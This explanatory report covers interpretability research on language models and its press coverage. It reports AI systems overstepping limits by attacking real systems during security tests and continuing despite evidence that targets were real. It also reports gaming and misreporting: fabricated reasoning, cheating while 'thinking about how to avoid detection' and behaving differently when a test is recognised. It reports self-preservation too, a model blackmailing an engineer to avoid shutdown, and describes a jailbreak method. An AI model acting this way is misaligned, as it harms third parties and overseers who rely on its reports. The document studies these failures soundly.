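When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route failed but the estimate stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The two routes seem to be separate, though the researchers caution against reading much into the exact wrong answers.

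Arithmetic also allowed the researchers to check their feature labels with unusual thoroughness. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. The plots exposed several mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For instance, they had thought the feature for 6 plus 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They expected labels for concepts like refusal to be worse, because no such complete set of examples exists for them.

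The same 6-plus-9 feature was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, because the year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing it with a feature for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This result is more impressive than the original sum because it shows the feature contributing to the same kind of addition in a very different context.

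When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the method taught in school, in which you add the ones and carry the 1. But the graph for the conversation contained the same parallel routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

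### When the written reasoning is false

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers compared three cases of this. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph contained the step it had written down, the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation.

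In the post, Anthropic wrote that its techniques had revealed "no evidence at all" of the calculation. But according to the paper, the method is incomplete and could have missed some computation. The model might, for example, have favored certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1. Finding no calculation would be stronger evidence if the method usually captured everything.

In the third case, the problem involved multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The graph suggested that Haiku had worked backward from the user's hint. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved its response away from 0.8.

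The researchers then changed the number in the hint without altering the model's internals. The written reasoning consistently arrived at the new number, while on the square-root problem the model kept getting 8 whatever the hint. Anyone with access to the chatbot could have run this second test, but the graph revealed the backward step and suggested what to test. It did not explain why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues described the example as somewhat artificial and noted that they had a clear guess about the mechanism before they looked.

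### How often it works, and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They picked the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how often the method would succeed on everyday conversations. The published examples are all successes, and the researchers called them "undoubtedly a biased sample."

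A trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Anthropic wrote in its post that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Models in use at the time could write thousands of words of reasoning.

The largest omission is attention. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one position to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrated this with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. According to the graph, the model chose B because of a feature that responds to text following "(b)" and was active on the correct answer. The graph leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers had to investigate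 further to find three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial to the choice. The researchers considered their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

A study of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, shows how misleading this omission can be. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply, then refused at the start of the next sentence. The graph suggested that features for the beginning of a sentence helped trigger the refusal. When the researchers switched those features off but kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused anyway, in slightly different words. When they let the attention patterns change too, the model kept complying. The features therefore contributed to the refusal mainly through their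 effect on attention, which the graph left out.

In the same study, the researchers predicted that if Haiku needed a new sentence to refuse, forbidding punctuation would delay the refusal. They tried this, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective, as expected.

Another problem is that the graph treats error nodes as inputs with no origin, so a path that reaches one stops. When Haiku refused a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see that refusal features were active but not what had activated them.

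An answer can also depend on a feature being inactive, and by default the graphs show only active ones. In conversations, Haiku's features for being unable to answer are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. The researchers found this by comparing a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an unknown "Michael Batkin." Activating the features for known answers made the model invent a sport for Batkin, such as chess. But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, so the circuit the researchers had drawn was evidently only part of the mechanism.

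Labels in the diagrams can make different features look like a single one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box marked "say during" would therefore stand for different features on different prompts.

They also measured more generally how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the first feature. This is respectable, but a long chain of arrows in a graph is less reliable than a single arrow. When the researchers disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original in the same way, the resulting changes were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences compounded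 over the following layers.

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed a problem. Finding a problem is much more informative, as with the false reasoning about the cosine.

### What outsiders have done with the tools

Anthropic released the open-source version in May 2025 in collaboration with Decode Research. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship program led the work. The *circuit-tracer* package computes the graph for a prompt, displays it in the same interface as the original papers, and lets users test the graph by setting features to chosen values. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a workshop paper about the package, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

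The package needs a transcoder that has already been trained, and training one takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for the version with 9 billion. Outsiders also cannot run the package on Haiku, because its parameters are private, so they cannot check Anthropic's graphs of its own models. They can still test whether the method works on other models.

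*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outside attempt to automate the slow work of labeling and grouping features. The method tests features on prompts that target the same concept in different contexts. Its developers had medium confidence in the results for short factual prompts on the smaller Gemma 2 model, and low confidence that the method would work for long reasoning or larger models without changes. They had checked whether the results were stable across prompts but had not yet done interventions, so the features might track the concepts without affecting the model's output.

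Anthropic's data suggest that the graphs vary more between prompts than the feature activity they represent. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features in the groups that the languages seemed to share. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs. Someone who compared only the graphs would underestimate how much the three computations had in common.

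Earlier research on circuits, most of which used other methods, had mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues cited Tigges and colleagues, who found that many circuit analyses hold across training stages and model sizes. They also cited Miller and colleagues, who found that scores for how faithfully a circuit reflects a model can change a lot with seemingly minor choices about how to switch components off. A circuit that scores high under one procedure may therefore score lower under another.

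A small circuit can also give the right answer without accounting for most of the computation. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for estimating which part of a model, at a given size, best reproduces the model's full output. In a variety of models, a small part made up mostly of early components was enough to reproduce the words assigned the highest probabilities. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a short explanation of why a model produced "Austin," but it also makes getting "Austin" from a pruned graph a fairly easy test to pass, because the most likely word can stay the same even after much of the network is removed.

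## How do companies use a model's internals to explain its behavior in public?

Researchers who trace how a model gets to "Austin" choose the question and know the right answer in advance. They have neither advantage when they investigate an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests, and it then had to explain why in public. It based part of its explanation on the models' activations. The need for such explanations was also one reason its interpretability team changed its priorities that December.

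Anyone who talked to Golden Gate Claude could see what the altered feature did. After an incident, though, researchers often want to know whether a model's written reasoning matched what it represented internally. More written reasoning can't settle this, because they doubt that it is reliable. They can also examine the model's activations for separate evidence, but a readout may pick up information that played no part in the model's decision.

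Anthropic had already made smaller claims of this kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in ordinary prose. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA has to rebuild the activations, but it works from the written description instead of a list of features. A good description therefore preserves information about the activations, but it can still contain false statements.

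Anthropic gave two examples in its public post about NLAs. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the NLA descriptions showed it "thinking about how to avoid detection." An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible. The second example is more convincing because researchers can check whether the training data accounts for the behavior, whereas they have no independent record of a model's thoughts about detection.

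Companies also make claims about a model's inner state in system cards, the long reports they publish with new models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* summarized Mythos Preview's 244-page system card for a general audience. It is much harder to establish what a model "knows" than what it did.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It produces a ranked list of words for each layer of a model at each point in the text. The list contains words that the current activations tend to make the model say, now or later, rather than a forecast of the next word.

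To compute it, the researchers start with the residual stream at one layer, a list of numbers h. A small change to any of these numbers passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations, both at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is a table of how much each final number changes for each small change in h. The researchers compute such tables over 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary training text, and average them to get one table for layer ℓ:

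J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the change and t′ the position where its effect appears. To read a new activation, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's own last steps, which rescale the result and use a matrix W to turn it into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

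For example, leave out the rescaling and suppose that h is (2, 1). In the final layer, the first number is the score for "legs" and the second is the score for "spider." The logit lens, an older method, applies the last steps directly to h, so it ranks "legs" first, by 2 to 1. The J-lens also accounts for the average effect of the later layers. If, on average, they halve the first number and replace the second with the sum of the original two, the J-lens gives (1, 3) and ranks "spider" first. This lets it find meaningful words in earlier layers, where the logit lens produces nonsense.

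Averaging separates a model's general tendency to talk about something from how the model uses it on one prompt. It also means the lens describes an activation's typical effect, which may differ from its effect in an unusual situation. A long security exercise is one such situation, because it has little in common with most training text.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The J-lens's list of words included "thoughts," "consciousness," "halfway" and "done," the last two of which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On other prompts, the lens picked up a bug in some code and an attempted attack hidden in search results.

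The paper's title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many brain processes run in parallel outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a space they can all read. The researchers argue that the representations found by the J-lens play a similar role in a language model. The model can report them, call them up when instructed, and use them in reasoning. When these representations are suppressed, the model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether a model has experiences. They found that most of a model's features lie outside this workspace, so the lens does not cover them.

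Two kinds of experiment provide evidence beyond the words the lens shows. In one, the researchers swapped the strengths of two words' directions in the activations and changed nothing else, as when they replaced "spider" with "ant." In the other, they examined models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, so they knew what there was to find. In a model inclined to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick." In some safety tests of other models, it showed "fake" and "fictional," and removing those representations could bring out hidden malicious behavior. The effect of removing them is better evidence than the words alone, since it suggests that the model had been holding back because it recognized the test.

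The basic lens handles only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to the averaging, where very noisy values from certain positions corrupt the result. An improved version, the R-lens, computes the Jacobians with a different rule for passing influence back through the layers. The J++ lens uses the same rule, but also sorts the activations into clusters and fits a Jacobian to each one. It then learns how much weight to give each cluster, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad ones, and applies a final filter to remove spurious words.

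In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. They asked readers to treat the work as they would a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. Anyone can try the lens on Neuronpedia, where the demo uses an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind has given outsiders tools to explain its models' behavior themselves. It released a large set of trained interpretability tools for its open Gemma 3 models on December 19, 2025, less than three weeks after announcing its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) says the tools are meant to help the AI safety community understand complex model behavior. Google's *Gemma Scope*, a page for developers, calls the toolkit a microscope and suggests using it to debug jailbreaks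 and hallucinations. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) also lists auditing AI agents and countering sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a release with sparse autoencoders for every layer of every model in the family, up to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes transcoders, some of them the cross-layer kind used in circuit tracing, and versions adapted to the chat models. The team had already made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, so the release was more a service to other researchers than a sign of confidence in the method.

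The announcement's illustration resembles Golden Gate Claude. A chatbot asked about its preferences first says it has none, but says it likes plundering when a "pirate" feature is turned up. Unlike Claude's parameters, Gemma's are public, so outsiders can repeat an experiment like this and look for features that don't behave as neatly. InfoQ wrongly reported that the tools were for Gemini 3, which would have been much bigger news because Gemini is Google's commercial model and its parameters are private.

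### Anthropic's September assessment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security exercise and entered real systems. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic at first thought these were closer to operational failures, and that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

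On September 9 Anthropic withdrew that explanation and added a fourth incident. It wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed." It was most concerned about the Mythos 5 case, in which the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. The researchers examined whether the evidence justified this belief, whether the belief affected the model's actions, and whether the model's internal state matched its words.

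The researchers first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. The researchers then edited the record and reran the model from just before it committed to its plan. When they strengthened the signs of a real target, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

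For the internal evidence, Anthropic mainly used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, rather than the J-lens. The T-lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in a large body of text. These were the main results for Mythos 5:

| Where the researchers looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Sentences describing the environment as simulated (T-lens) | Words such as "perhaps" elevated at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched control |
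| 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated (NLA) | 44 (19%) had a description indicating that it was real |
| 2,430 answers claiming that the actions were harmless (NLA) | 103 (4%) had a stable sign of rationalization |

The T-lens difference is small. The 19% is more striking, but Anthropic gave no comparison figure, such as how often NLAs describe things as real when a model is in an actual simulation. "Real" is also ambiguous, since a description of a real web page may only mean that the page loaded properly. Anthropic suggested an innocent explanation for the 4%. In those answers the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarize the text.

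In the incident involving an unreleased research model, the tools found signs of rationalization at one point in the model's reasoning but no other evidence of unwritten doubts, so they evidently don't find hidden doubts wherever researchers look. In follow-up answers, the researchers found signs of rationalization in 10 of the 210 cases where the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. They found no reliable signal in answers where it acknowledged the targets were real and stopped. This is a better comparison than the one Anthropic offered for Mythos 5, but answers that end in stopping contain no argument for continuing, so the text itself could again explain why the tools' results differ.

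Anthropic called the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own and only "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its beliefs. It put more trust in the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Its main findings, that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly, do not depend on interpretability. The activations matter mainly for judging whether Mythos 5 in some sense knew better, which Anthropic did not claim to have settled.

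Anthropic considered the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks or of attempts to evade oversight, and it could not identify a single cause in training. Before release, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's behavior in tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, according to the Mythos 5 system card. It later acknowledged that its auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

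One result shows why evidence other than a model's own account is useful. An automated monitor that could read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident, but it flagged about 50% when researchers hid the reasoning. This increase didn't require reading the model's activations.

### The UK testing incident

Mythos 5 was also the main model in a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. In nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real,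 or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test.

AISI and Anthropic shared their findings and published separate analyses in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) analysed the model's actions, answers and written reasoning instead of its activations. They edited the model's summary of its work so far to add evidence that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the target.

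After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis of motivated reasoning. They suggested that alignment training might generalize less well to long tasks than to direct questions, but could not test this without detailed information about the training. Their results make Anthropic's September finding of bias more credible, because a second team found a similar pattern in a different incident without using Anthropic's internal tools.

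Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined what the model's actions revealed about its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compared Anthropic's analysis with AISI's. Both analyses found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggested that improved training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognized a test.

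A model that believes its targets are fake may be more willing to attack them, while one that suspects researchers are checking its behavior may hold back. Written reasoning reveals either belief only when the model writes it down. Researchers could in principle use the J-lens experiment that removed "fake" and "fictional" to test whether the newer models still behave well when they don't recognize a test.

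### What can outsiders check?

Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident from its September assessment. Readers can check whether Anthropic quoted it fairly, count how often the model called its surroundings simulated, and ask another model to judge the same evidence. They can also try NLAs and the J-lens on open models, using public code and Neuronpedia's demos.

As with circuit tracing, outsiders cannot run the tools on Anthropic's own models, so readers must trust that Anthropic ran the analyses correctly and that its published NLA excerpts are typical. They must also accept its definitions. For example, Anthropic counted a sign of rationalization as "stable" only if it covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five NLA attempts, and a different threshold could change the 4% figure.

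Many of the behavioral percentages also involve judgment, because language models did much of the grading and Anthropic could not check all of it by hand. Anthropic was more confident in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. Readers also cannot verify its statement that a search starting from about 481 million transcripts found no other incident of similar or worse severity. The company's first, much smaller search had missed the fourth incident.

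Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. Anthropic did not mention access to activations when describing the agreement, so it is unclear whether METR can repeat the internal analyses.

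## How did the news media report these results?

Most people learn about these demonstrations from reporters rather than from the technical papers. Reporters work from the papers, the companies' posts and interviews with researchers. Claims often became stronger between the papers and the news stories, sometimes before they reached a reporter.

### May 2024: a preliminary result becomes a map of the mind

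Templeton and colleagues gave their paper on Claude 3 Sonnet a technical title, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and called the research "very preliminary." Anthropic announced it to the public in a post titled *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, which twice described the work as the "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model."

Most of the caveats remained at this step. Anthropic told readers that it had found only a small subset of the model's concepts, and that it still had to show that the features could improve safety. It also explained that a feature for flattery means Claude could flatter users, not that it will.

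Anthropic also strengthened one claim, writing that because changing the features changes the model's behavior, they are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. The researchers had no rigorous test of this, and changing the features isn't one by itself. Anthropic also left out two figures that would have made the map look less complete: the share of the activations that the features missed, and the share of dictionary entries that never became active.

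The New York Times' *A.I.’s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious*, published alongside the paper, was more restrained than the company's post. The Times wrote in the subheading that the researchers "claim to have found clues." The reporter began by explaining that if a chatbot names Tokyo as the American city with the best food, nobody can really say why.

The newspaper also quoted a hopeful outside expert, Jacob Andreas of MIT. He compared the research to the study of how people work, which has helped to cure diseases, and said that understanding models would help people spot problems in advance and build better controls. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* repeated the quotation to support the hope that companies "will soon have much more control" over their models, although Andreas gave no timeline in the words it quoted.

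The New York Times was less restrained at the end of May, when it promoted an interview with Josh Batson on its podcast *Hard Fork* as an explanation of how the Golden Gate experiment represents "a major breakthrough."

Other outlets varied in their headlines and in how carefully they reported the results. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) implied that the whole model had been mapped, but the first sentence mentioned only "portions of the 'mind.'" Axios also quoted the paper's caveat, omitted from Anthropic's post, that the researchers had no estimate of how many features there were and did not know how they would tell if they had found them all.

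VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* compared steering to "AI mind control." The article credited the "first ever detailed look" line to the paper, but it comes from Anthropic's announcement. This is a small mistake, but readers may reasonably trust a research paper more than an announcement. The article also reported that the largest models have billions of features, although the researchers had said they could not estimate the total.

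Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024) changed Anthropic's claim the most. Anthropic had written that its techniques might one day help monitor models for dangerous behavior. The blog's headline presented this to readers interested in legal compliance as something auditors could already do.

Almost everybody kept the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature," a simplification that came from the researchers themselves. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the paper, praised the work but objected to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. According to the notes, most of the feature's activity has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name gives "a false sense of security." Templeton and colleagues had shown the weaker activations in their paper, but a news reader would see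 only the name.

### March 2025: which caveats reached the reader?

Anthropic again used a plainer and bolder title for the public when it released the circuit-tracing papers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* became *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Three of the news articles that followed were Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, for Fortune; Perrigo, in *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, for TIME; and VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. Several claims can be followed through all three stages:

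| Subject | Papers | Anthropic's post | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning rhymes | Planned words in about half of the poems examined | Claude plans ahead; no figure | All three: Claude plans ahead; no figure |
| The capital of Texas | Two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut | Reasoning "rather than regurgitating" | VentureBeat: reasoning rather than "merely regurgitating" |
| The invented calculation | No sign of one, but the method could have missed it | "No evidence at all" | Kahn: "no evidence at all" |
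| How often the method works | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | Left out | Left out by all three |
| How much it captures | A small fraction of the model's mechanisms | "Only captures a fraction" | Perrigo and VentureBeat: the same words |
| Safety audits | Warning against exaggerating the method's readiness | "New possibilities" for auditing | Kahn: "new possibilities" for auditing |

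The three articles mostly reported the limits that Anthropic included in its post and omitted most of those that appeared only in the papers. Kahn's article was a partial exception. It explained that the method doesn't capture how the model shifts its attention between parts of a prompt, a major limitation that Anthropic's post had not mentioned. Three articles are a small sample, but they suggest that a company's choice of caveats for its post has more effect on what the public learns than the length of the paper's limitations section.

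The researchers also made stronger claims in interviews than in print. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that they suspected similar mechanisms existed beyond their examples but could not guarantee it. Batson, a co-author, told VentureBeat that planning "is probably happening all over the place," an informed guess that may well be right.

Some of the changes were plain mistakes. Kahn reported that Claude had invented a calculation on an easier question that it could answer almost instantly, but this happened on the hard cosine problem. On the easier square root problem, Claude's written reasoning matched the graph.

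VentureBeat ended its article with a caution from Batson that "the work has really just begun" and that understanding a model's representations "doesn't tell us how it uses them." Both sentences appear word for word in Anthropic's May 2024 post. The second was out of date by March 2025, because the new papers tried to show how a model uses its representations. Repeating it could make the article sound careful without telling readers what was wrong with the new method.

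Coverage further removed from the original research made the method sound faster and more conclusive. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* described researchers watching the model's processes "unfold in real time," although analyzing a single short prompt takes hours. TechSpot, retelling an MIT Technology Review article, wrote that the findings "prove we can finally see" how models operate, then added "at least in part." It also repeated Batson's description of the work as only the tip of the iceberg.

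### One body of research, two stories

Journalists sometimes describe this research as scientists opening the black box. The headline of Pastor's *AI Models Have Always Been a Big Black Box* ends with "Until Now." MIT Technology Review prominently endorsed this account when it named mechanistic interpretability one of its breakthrough technologies for 2026.

The other story in the press was that nobody understands AI. VandeHei and Allen began their June 2025 Axios column, *The scariest AI reality*, by calling it an "indisputable truth" that the companies don't know exactly why or how their models work. The column had a political point, since Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Oddly, part of the evidence was ChatGPT's own explanation of the problem, which the columnists had a person at OpenAI confirm. The confirmation was necessary because chatbots' explanations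 of their own workings are unreliable, as Haiku's false account of its arithmetic had shown a few months earlier.

In April 2026 the New York Times Magazine published Oliver Whang's article "We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem." In the passages quoted on Wladawsky-Berger's blog, Whang suggested treating AI "more like a natural phenomenon than a human invention" and warned that people might never fully explain why a model chooses one diagnosis over another. Whang also wrote that interpretability researchers work amid a rush of new models and "breathless media coverage."

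Both stories draw on the same research, often in the same article. VandeHei and Allen's June column included a statement from Anthropic about its interpretability team's "significant strides" and referred readers to *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. In September 2026, they wrote that the companies can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it. A few paragraphs later, they quoted Google DeepMind describing its tools as a microscope for seeing what models are "thinking about."

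The companies and their executives also combine the two stories. In a 2025 essay, Amodei called the developers' lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology," a line that both Axios and its critics quote. He also recounted how Chris Olah and others set out to learn how the models work. Anthropic began its March 2025 post by admitting that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do," then described some of what it had learned.

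These stories are compatible because one is about the progress researchers have made and the other is about what remains. Identifying millions of features in a commercial model, up from almost none, is a large advance, but researchers could still understand very little of the model. A headline usually has room for only one of these points. Readers who see only the stories about progress may think the problem is nearly solved, and those who see only the others may not know there has been any progress.

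The second story also contains exaggerations. In their September column, VandeHei and Allen wrote that leading companies had never before created entire divisions to understand what they had made. But drug companies have long employed scientists to find out how their products work, and doctors prescribed lithium for decades without a settled explanation of its effects. Amodei's phrase "essentially unprecedented" is easier to defend if he meant engineered technology rather than discovered substances.

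### Microscopes, brain scans, minds and thoughts

In the TIME article, Olah said that people arguing about whether AI really understands "don't really have productive language" for the subject. He thought they fundamentally wanted to ask how a model produces a behavior, and he hoped interpretability would allow more specific claims and make the debate less polarized. For now, readers mostly get metaphors, many of them from the researchers.

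The microscope is probably the best of these comparisons. It correctly suggests that a new instrument can reveal structure that nobody could find by observing behavior, and that it shows only a small area at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used it to introduce the limitations of their methods: "Like any microscope, our tools are limited in what they can see." They also compared features to cells, but warned readers not to take this too literally, because a feature is still less clearly defined than a cell.

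The microscope metaphor is misleading because a microscope shows the specimen itself, while circuit-tracing graphs describe a trained imitation of parts of the model, with labels and groupings that people chose.

Brain scans are the other common comparison. Kahn compared circuit tracing to fMRI, Data Privacy and Security Insider compared the 2024 method to a CAT scan, and Anthropic mentioned MRI and EEG in its information sheet for businesses. The comparison conveys that researchers record activity while the model does a task and look for patterns associated with that task. But fMRI mainly shows which regions are active, and a feature usually has no region of its own because it is a pattern spread over many neurons.

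A brain scan is also a poor comparison for the experiments, because fMRI measures brain activity without changing it, whereas interpretability researchers can alter one feature and run the same prompt again. Anthropic made a better comparison when it likened the rabbit experiment to neuroscientists stimulating part of a brain with electrical currents. Perrigo reported another such test, in which researchers suppressed the rhyming feature and the model ended the couplet with "jaguar." Batson gave this freedom to experiment as his reason for predicting, in Fortune, that within "another year or two" people would know more about how these models think than about how people think. The two years end in March 2027, and it isn't clear how anyone would judge whether the prediction came true.

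Perrigo also pointed out that a brain scan is fuzzy, while every number inside a neural network is available. This is true and important, but the article went on to say that the new tool showed "in perfect HD" which features and circuits were active. Translating the numbers into features is inexact, and researchers had complete access to the activations long before they could interpret any of them.

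"Mind" and "thoughts" are the most suggestive words. "Mapping the mind" has some basis in the 2024 results, because features with related meanings tended to have similar directions. For example, the researchers found features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the film *Vertigo* near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But the map covered one layer of the network, and readers could take the title to mean that Anthropic had surveyed a whole mind, or had established that the model has one.

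The word "thoughts" is useful because it distinguishes what happens inside the model from what it writes. When Lindsey and colleagues said that Haiku reasons "in its head," they explained in a note that they meant the computation before each word comes out. A feature for "rabbit" that is active before the line begins and influences its wording does part of what a person's thought of a rabbit would do. Anthropic put quotation marks around "thinking" when it described this result, but not around "thoughts" in the title.

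Calling a model's computation "thoughts" can mislead readers, because thoughts usually belong to someone who has motives and knows what they are. TechSpot wrote that when Claude explains its addition by describing the method taught in school, it is "concealing its actual, bizarre reasoning process." But Claude can't conceal a method it has no way to report, and Anthropic had written that Claude "seems to be unaware" of how it adds.

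Kahn similarly wrote that Claude was capable of "lying about its chain of thought in order to please a user," and VentureBeat wrote in its full headline that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies." Lindsey and colleagues instead called the answer that followed the user's hint motivated reasoning, and the invented calculation "bullshitting," the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for making up an answer without regard for whether it is true. Lying usually means believing one thing and saying another, but Haiku had not worked out the cosine, so it had no correct answer to hide. It did give a false account of how it reached its answer. Calling that "lying" might be fair if researchers could show that Haiku internally represented the account as false, but their graphs didn't show that.

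### Is "nobody understands it" misleading too?

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) replied to the June 2025 Axios column, in which VandeHei and Allen had written that Anthropic didn't know why Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer during a safety test. Salvaggio pointed out that the testers had written the scenario, including the engineer's affair and the plan to shut the model down, and had left the model little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept the shutdown. The model chose blackmail 84% of the time. Salvaggio argued that it was continuing the kind of story it had been given, so its behavior posed no mystery about moral reasoning.

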